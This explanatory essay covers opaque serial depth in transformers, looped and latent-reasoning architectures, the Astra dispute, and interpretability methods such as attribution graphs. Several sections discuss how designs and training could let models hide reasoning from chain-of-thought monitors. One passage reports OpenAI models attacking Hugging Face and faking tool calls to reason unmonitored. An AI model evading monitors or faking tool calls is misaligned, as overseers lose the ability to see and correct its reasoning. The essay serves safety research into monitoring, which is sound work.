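The argument helps with safety only if harmful plans also require long sequences of reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that many do. For example, an AI that wanted to run an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company might have to develop a strategy and revise it several times. They accept that a model could do some harmful things without much sequential reasoning.

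### Counting the steps

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can compute between tokens, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Normalisation could be its own layer or part of another, and an attention block performs more sequential steps than a single matrix multiplication.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead break the computation down into a circuit. This is a directed acyclic graph in which each node, called a gate, performs one simple operation. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of a network f is then

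Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the length of the longest path in C.

The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this condition, a huge table of every possible input and its output would count as a shallow circuit for any network.

Some nodes, such as the input tokens and the sampled tokens, count as readable. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth needed to compute any readable node from the readable nodes before it. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens has about the same opaque serial depth as a single token, because each sampled token is readable and the depth count restarts there.

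Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the multiplications in a layer can happen at once, so they take one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a gate can add only two at a time. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

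| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of each hidden layer from four neurons to eight would raise this maximum only to 11.

The same method works for full language models. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, of which 22 use a sliding window of 512 tokens and four use full attention. A layer with a sliding window takes up to 169 steps, and a layer with full attention takes up to 181 at the maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The embedding and the final prediction add 48 steps, so the total is

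22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound for T tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Each model has between 170 and 190 steps per layer, so the bound depends mostly on the number of layers. Text length has a small effect because attention adds up more terms when the text is longer. Going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens adds 140 steps to the largest model, or about 1%.

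These figures are upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Sheffield and colleagues lowered the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954 by allowing more powerful gates and running more operations in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours, gives 5,728. A twofold difference between two models therefore means little unless the same method produced both numbers.

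Even then, a difference in depth can have several causes. The calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about as many active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs reduce depth. But their example also had 28 layers instead of Gemma's 48, and they measured it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

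### Up, right and down

In a standard transformer, an opaque path can move right only while it also moves up. Other designs let a path move right without moving up, or return to the bottom without passing through a readable token. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the width of the vectors. The last column shows how the depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

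| Design | Where an opaque path can go | Growth of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up, and right at no extra cost | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | Up, and right at a cost for every token | (L + T) log D |
| Whole stack repeated k times per token | Up, k times as far | kL(log T + log D) |
| Latent chain of thought with C steps | Up, right and back down | CL(log T + log D) |
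| Persistent opaque memory | From one use of the model to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent layer updates a state at each token and passes it to the next token. With 32 layers and 10,000 tokens, a path can make 32 steps up and 10,000 steps to the right. Sampled tokens don't interrupt the path, because the layer passes the state forward separately from them.

Some recurrent models have much less depth than this because the definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same result. Mamba, a recurrent design, uses updates that a computer can combine in parallel. Combining 10,000 updates in pairs takes about 14 rounds instead of 10,000 steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore estimate that a Mamba model is only moderately deeper than a similar transformer, even if it runs one token at a time.

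Latent chain of thought can lengthen the unwritten path much more. In Coconut, a 2024 method, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input after each pass instead of sampling a token. If people cannot read these vectors, 1,000 such steps multiply the depth of unwritten reasoning by 1,000. For a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

A memory that stores activations removes even this limit, because the model can read an entry, process it further and write it back any number of times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of writes would still bound the opaque depth, but the bound would probably be too high to be reassuring. A memory that stores readable text does not raise the opaque depth.

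Text diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly, show that readable steps do not always reveal reasoning. If every draft counts as readable, the opaque depth is that of a single revision. But if one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

### Loops and shared keys and values

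A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. On a test of school-level maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers had to match the expected format.

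In the basic design, each loop reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in the same loop, so the model behaves like a deeper transformer in which several layers share weights. Its opaque depth grows with the number of loops but hardly at all with the length of the text.

Sharing K/V storage between loops can remove this limit. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues gave each token a fixed number of slots, c, and had loop i read and write slot i mod c (the remainder when i is divided by c). With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites the keys and values from loop 1. When the next token runs loop 1, it reads what earlier tokens produced in loop 6, so this attention edge leads down from loop 6 to loop 1.

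Each token can now start five loops further along than the one before it. A path through 1,000 tokens can therefore include about 5,000 loops, compared with ten in the basic design. The model still has to produce tokens for this computation, but they could be meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that with this kind of sharing, opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

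A developer might adopt the technique just to save memory. With four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on a conversation benchmark without retraining, compared with 5.63 for the standard setup. These scores do not show that the model used the longer path for reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state, which adds a downward edge more directly. On average, the model then needed one or two fewer loops to settle on a prediction.

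Sharing does not remove the limit when a higher layer reuses a lower layer's keys and values, because the edge still leads up.

### Feeding the top vector back in

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, add a downward edge but keep the sampled tokens. Their model combines each new token's embedding e with the top-layer vector h from the previous position:

input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e),

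where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token thus controls how much of each number in the transformed top vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

In the 100-token example, feedback at every position lets the cell at position 50 after layer 16 also depend on the 833 cells at earlier positions that cannot affect it in a standard transformer.

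Wang and colleagues write that feedback does not change how the total depth of generation grows, since producing T tokens takes on the order of T × L sequential steps either way. This is correct, but it counts paths that go through sampled tokens. In a standard transformer, a path must go through a sampled token after every L layers. With feedback, the top vector is passed forward along with the sampled token, so a path can follow the vector and avoid the tokens. The opaque depth therefore rises from about L layers to about T × L. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

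The models had a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens solved 70.7% of the problems on the GSM8K maths benchmark, compared with 68.4% for a standard model trained on as many tokens. On the harder MATH-500, the scores were 49.0% and 46.4%. The feedback model needed about 1.5 times as much training compute. Before fine-tuning, feedback often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the vectors carried some intermediate results. This effect was weaker after the models had learned from ordinary written solutions.

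Another of their experiments suggests that the model made little use of the longest paths. They took four solutions averaging 420 tokens, each generated one token at a time with feedback, and tried to reconstruct the stored keys and values by processing all positions in parallel. Three passes reproduced them to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three parallel passes should not have come so close if the model had relied on a chain of hundreds of dependent passes. Training may explain this, because it used at most three passes, so the model learned to carry information through feedback over only two token steps. A model trained over longer stretches might use much more of the available depth.

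Developers have a growing incentive to try such designs. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare ten designs that carry vectors from one position into the processing of later positions, eight of them from 2026. Their own design lets every attention and MLP block read the outputs of deeper blocks at the previous position. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, while adding about 1.1% more computation per generated token. It also had a lower prediction loss than the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes tested.

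### Which steps count as readable?

Opaque depth depends heavily on which nodes count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a node's contents. Another test is whether training optimised the node to resemble human language.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a stricter test. A node counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

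- The model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its outputs are still limited to tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special tokens with a clear purpose.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a coded version of its own activations.

They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A developer can work it out before training, from the planned architecture, training method and use. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, it is approximately

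L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (4 × 11 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 they calculated by hand. Doubling the length of the text adds one step per layer.

The two groups can disagree about the same model. In some experiments, the model feeds a weighted mixture of token embeddings back in instead of a single chosen token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pre-training. For 1,000 steps of reasoning, the depth would be about 1,000 times greater under Sheffield and colleagues' stricter test than under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' test.

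By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A latent-reasoning model could exceed the current maximum after a few steps.

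DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two unusually deep open-weight models. Twice in each of its 61 layers, it repeatedly normalises a table of 16 numbers. This takes about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in total. The steps have no learned parameters and work on very few numbers, so they can hardly contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their definition that these steps count towards the longest path, which would be 25% shorter without them.

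Kimi-K3 is a harder case. It uses recurrent layers whose updates a computer can combine in parallel, but less efficiently than Mamba's. Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. The two exceptions show that the same number of steps can allow very different amounts of reasoning.

### The dispute over Astra

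In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of its Astra model. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

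If that figure covers everything between readable tokens, Astra is very different from a model that reasons for thousands of steps in hidden vectors. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* calls the statement reassuring and guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. It also relays the argument that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

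But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the comparison does not give a number. It also does not show how Astra compares with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the growth rate they estimate, an increase of that size would normally take three to six years.

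The blog post also quotes a concern from Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, that OpenAI might be using few loops now but could easily increase the number. It is unknown how many loops would be useful. Huginn ran up to 64, but according to an AI-written survey in the post, the largest looped model in the academic literature, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

It is also unclear whether Pachocki's figure describes one token or a whole answer. If Astra's loops shared keys and values as Huginn's can, each token could stay within the limit while the opaque path grew with the length of the text. There is no public evidence that Astra shares them this way.

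In an informal test for signs of extra hidden depth in September 2026, OpenAI models had to solve long chains of simple calculations without writing out any reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next-best model could before its success rate fell to half. It used statistical shortcuts on some problems, but it still managed chains about three times as long on versions designed to prevent them. Astra is clearly better at this kind of task, but either better training or greater depth could explain why.

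Sheffield and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. They consider greater depth a possible cause but say the actual cause is unclear. Pachocki had said that chain-of-thought monitoring was already becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture.

### Shallow models can still hide reasoning

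A limit on depth is useful only if it is low enough to prevent the reasoning that a monitor needs to catch. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity about this, and the post on Astra quotes him as saying that they so far think a limit has to be very low to achieve much. The post also cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. If this held over a larger range, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. According to the post, the estimate is uncertain, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

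Evading a monitor may not take much hidden reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some of them faked calls to software tools in their transcripts. The post's author concluded that a model only has to work out how to fake a tool call, which can then give it room to reason unmonitored, so it does not have to plan a whole escape between two tokens.

Even when reasoning passes through tokens, the text may not state it openly. One proposed safeguard is to penalise bad outputs during training but never the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that this can still make the chain of thought misleading. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so training rewards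 both.

NLS depth would not reflect this change. A chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it garbled or misleading, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers could calculate in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for trained models that could complement NLS depth. Researchers paraphrase the chain of thought and check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, the model probably did not depend on a code hidden in the wording. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar phrasing can also confuse a model.

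Depth also doesn't measure how many models are reasoning together. A large group of agents that exchange activations could do far more hidden work than one agent, even if the longest path were the same length. Redwood Research therefore calls opaque serial depth an incomplete proxy for this kind of communication. It has asked companies to disclose separately whether their agents communicate through activations, store shared memories as activations, or receive parts of each other's K/V.

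## What the grid leaves out

Reachability, path counts and depth depend only on the connections between cells, so they don't describe what the vectors contain. The edge weights that researchers add supply only part of this missing information.

### Several messages in one cell

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Layers can write to different subspaces (sets of directions) of the same vector. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use the same vector without affecting each other.

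Suppose the vector at "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" has four numbers, where the first two encode the name and the last two encode the word before it. A head in the next layer copies only the name to a later position. The grid then has a path from "Aunt" through "Sally" to the later position, even though the second edge carries nothing about "Aunt". If another head copies the previous word to the same position, a grid with merged heads has one edge for both pieces of information, and blocking that edge removes both.

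The stream's limited size pushes models to share vectors in this way. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote, to free up space. The grid does not distinguish these erasures from other contributions.

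The part of a vector that matters can be very small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. Most of these signals used a single direction. Removing some of them on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts often changed the model's performance, even though the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. Such a signal would barely affect a score based on the vector's length. The paper also compares IOI prompts in four languages. The model reused the same heads and MLPs, but the signals between them often differed by language.

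### Redirecting attention

A token can also affect a prediction through the queries and keys, by changing which positions a later head reads.

Suppose a model reads "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Then Aunt" and must predict either "Sally" or "Bob". In layer 1, a head copies each word into the cell to its right, so the cell at "Sally" holds "Aunt" and the cell at "Bob" holds "Uncle". In layer 2, a head at the last position compares its own word with these copied words. If a match scores 3, a mismatch scores 0, and we consider only the positions of the two names, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.953 and "Bob" a weight of 0.047. If the value at "Sally" adds 2 to the lead of "Sally" over "Bob", and the value at "Bob" subtracts 2, the weighted lead is 0.953 × 2 − 0.047 × 2 = 1.81.

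| Change | Weight on "Sally" | Weight on "Bob" | Lead of "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1.81 |
| "Doctor" replaces the first "Aunt" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Same replacement, layer-2 weights held fixed | 0.953 | 0.047 | 1.81 |
| A third word also matches, but its value is zero | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.93 |

The whole lead depends on the first "Aunt", although the layer-2 head copies only names. A method that holds attention weights fixed gives that word no credit. In the last row, an edge that carries a vector of zeros halves the lead, because it takes attention away from "Sally". Any score based on the vector an edge carries would be zero for this edge.

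### Effects that do not add up

The attention step is a sum once the weights are fixed, but the MLP is not. Suppose two edges lead into an MLP, carrying x and y, and each value is 1 if that edge's input arrives and 0 otherwise. One neuron could compute max(x + y − 1, 0), which is 1 only if both inputs arrive. Two neurons together could compute min(x + y, 1), which is 1 if either arrives.

| | Output with both inputs | Loss without x | Loss without y |
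|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one input at a time assigns a total effect of 2 when the output needs both inputs and 0 when either is enough, although the output is 1 in both cases. Shapley values give each input one half in both cases, which adds up correctly but doesn't show whether the output needs both inputs or just one. For this reason, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates.

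Something like the OR case appears in a production model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating a name it had seen earlier. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads start attending to the name when earlier ones stop.

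Normalisation also makes edges interact. Suppose it divides a vector by its length, and two edges deliver (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, so the result is (0.6, 0.8). Without the second edge, the result would be (1, 0). The second edge therefore lowers the first number from 1 to 0.6, even though it adds nothing to that number directly. Methods that treat the divisor as a constant miss this effect.

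### Induction heads in two graphs

The layer-2 head in the "Aunt Sally" example is a simple induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs, where they worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token and does almost nothing.

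In these models, an induction head relies on a "previous-token head", which does the same job as the layer-1 head in the example.

The grid shows the example as an edge from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" in layer 1 and an edge from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" in layer 2. On another text, the same two heads would produce edges between other positions, and the grid wouldn't show that the mechanism is the same. The component graph shows the mechanism as a single edge from the previous-token head to the key input of the induction head, whatever the text. But it merges token positions, so it doesn't show which name the model copied or from which position.

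The example also shows a problem with multiplying edge weights along paths. Elhage and colleagues explain that one head can feed another through the second head's query, key or value. The two attention patterns multiply, as they do in rollout, only in the value case, where the second head passes on what the first one moved. When the researchers removed these value-to-value chains from a two-layer model and kept all attention patterns fixed, the model's prediction loss changed little. The induction heads depended on the key connection, which products of weights do not describe. Elhage and colleagues speculate that value chains matter more in larger models. They later found a software bug in their diagram of the connections. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head as important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

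Merging attention heads can hide why a model answers yes or no. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in separate prompts, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both, information moved from "banana" to the colour word, and differences between the features at "banana" did not explain the different answers. However, different sets of heads moved the information. "Concordance heads" attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and "discordance heads" did so when it clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish right from wrong answers to "18+5=23?".

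### Attribution graphs

Researchers can divide each cell of the grid into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Circuit Tracing*.

They first trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active per token, out of as many as 30 million in the Haiku version.

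To build an attribution graph for one prompt, researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original MLP output, so the corrected model gives exactly the same result as the original. The graph has nodes for the active features at each token and layer, the token embeddings, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, which must pass a threshold for the feature to become active.

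Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, losing about 20% of the behaviour the full graph explains.

These graphs can separate two messages in one cell and trace influence through the MLPs, but they do not show why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces Haiku's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended there. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

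The error terms can also hide too much of the computation. They receive no edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. A graph of active features also does not show, by default, which features were suppressed, such as the "can't answer" features that known names suppress in Haiku.

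A feature's position on the layer axis can also mislead. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but a worse guide to which layers of the original model did the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer above a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors are part of the cause.

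Later tools keep some of these simplifications. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically groups and labels the nodes of attribution graphs, uses individual MLP neurons in its experiments and still blocks credit from passing through queries and keys.

### Explaining where attention goes

If a query and a key are both sums of features, the attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. A hundred features on each side give 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues rank these terms by size and record how much each head contributes to every edge.

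Kamath and colleagues had to change the graph to do this, because the number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They place features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, as in the grid. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear.

The new graph shows why Haiku attended to "Sally". Heads at the last position searched both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This mechanism is less literal than the one in the two-layer models, where the keys recorded the previous token.

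For the question about World War II, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of the options. The researchers changed the model's choice by weakening this feature on option B and adding it to another option. Because of error terms, they could not see how the model had determined which option should get the feature.

This method explains each score separately, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. ACC++, from Franco and colleagues, accounts for this competition. It splits the output of every earlier head and MLP into pieces along the directions that a given head's queries and keys can detect. It then removes the most influential pieces, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the edges of a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs at particular token positions,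 so the graph shows both where something happened and which part of the model did it. On IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the graphs averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for its previous version.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal in words. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit the texts that strongly activate it significantly more often than it fit random texts. By this lenient criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

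Other researchers replace the attention layers themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, with only a few active at a time. In February 2026, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* combined these heads with transcoders to cover the whole model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that explain each head's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match, including some that represent semantic categories.

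### Tracing credit through keys and queries

UNPACK, a May 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, needs no trained features. It starts with the score of the predicted token and passes credit for that score down to the components that produced it. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the source positions according to what each contributed. It then gives one third of each position's share to the components that built the key, one third to those that built the query and one third to those that built the value.

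In the "Aunt Sally" example, reading "Sally" contributed 0.953 × 2, or 1.91. UNPACK would pass a third of this, 0.64, through the key to the layer-1 head that recorded "Aunt". This improves on methods that hold attention fixed, which would pass zero. But replacing the first "Aunt" removed the whole lead, and removing the value at "Sally" would remove it too. No division of a fixed total can credit both with their full effect, so the equal thirds are a convention. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under the other choices they tried.

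UNPACK was tested on the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where "name mover" heads copy a name to the output and "S-inhibition" heads change the name movers' queries to steer them away from the repeated name. UNPACK found S-inhibition heads among the name movers' query inputs in every case, with a median rank of 1. It found them among the key inputs in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. It also found previous-token heads among the key inputs of induction heads in 98% of cases. These rankings leave out the first layer, where high credit is not specific to the task.

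### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Splitting a model into smaller parts does not guarantee a better explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing them damages that task more than others). It covered six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

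The researchers used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to select the top 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. The first results column gives the median share of an example's selected parts that belonged to this circuit. The second gives the extra accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

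| Parts | Scoring method | Share that recurs | Extra loss on own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific. Circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent, and in Gemma 2 2B, circuits of features were about as specific and only slightly more consistent.

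For the same task, the two scoring methods found circuits of heads and MLPs with only 23% of their combined parts in common. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had more in common, at 56%. Part of the overlap between tasks may be real, since a model can use the same general-purpose parts for many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was an exception, in that removing the parts unique to its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

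The test undermines the idea that a task has a single circuit that any good method would find. However, it merged token positions, so it does not show how consistent the edges of a grid are.

### Three meanings of "information"

Whether information from a token reaches a cell also depends on what "information" means. In Shannon's theory, the information that a cell Z holds about a fact X is the amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about X:

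I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. This is a property of a whole collection of texts, not of a single prompt. A more practical measure is what a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors, can decode. Neither measure shows what the model uses.

Suppose a cell holds two independent random bits, *a* and *b*, and we want to know whether they are equal. The cell determines the answer, so it holds one bit of Shannon information about it. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. If later layers read only *a*, the model uses none of this information, because knowing *a* alone doesn't help predict whether the bits are equal.

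Trained models show gaps of this kind. In the introspection tests on OLMo 3 32B, for example, a classifier could read the answer from an early checkpoint's vectors long before the model could give it. The opposite mismatch is also possible. The experiment by Franco and colleagues shows that removing a signal that is a tiny part of the vector can change the model's behaviour.

A cell can hold Shannon information about a token even when the grid has no path from that token to the cell. "Eiffel" makes "Tower" likely, so a probe on the cell at "Eiffel" could often predict the next word, even though the causal mask prevents "Tower" from influencing that cell. A successful probe is therefore evidence that information flowed from a token to the probed cell only if the experimenter varies that token independently of the rest of the text.

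A vector's length does not measure how much information it holds. A long vector that is the same for every text holds no Shannon information, although the output may still depend on it.

### What a coarse graph is good for

The grid's edges follow directly from the architecture, so it needs no trained features and no choice of how to divide credit. Trained features can introduce errors, and Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, used without error terms, predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

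A coarse graph can also reliably rule out influence. Each cell contains every feature, neuron and head output at its token and layer, so if no path leads from one cell to another, no feature in the first can influence a feature in the second, including through queries and keys. A finer graph of the same computation can rule out more routes, but any route it contains must also exist in the grid.

Coarse summaries can also tell us about behaviour. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* built its token-and-layer graphs by adding up feature-level scores. It compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three question-answering benchmarks. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and depended less on a single dominant node. Because the scores are computed with attention held fixed, they cannot show why the model attended to one retrieved passage instead of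 another.

Interventions can recover some of what the attention weights miss. In the "Aunt Sally" example, blocking the layer-1 edge from "Aunt" to "Sally" removes the record that the layer-2 key relies on, and the lead of "Sally" falls from 1.81 to 0. Blocking the same edge while holding the layer-2 attention weights at their original values leaves the lead at 1.81. The comparison shows that "Aunt" affected the prediction by redirecting attention, even though the grid treats each cell's contents as a single vector.
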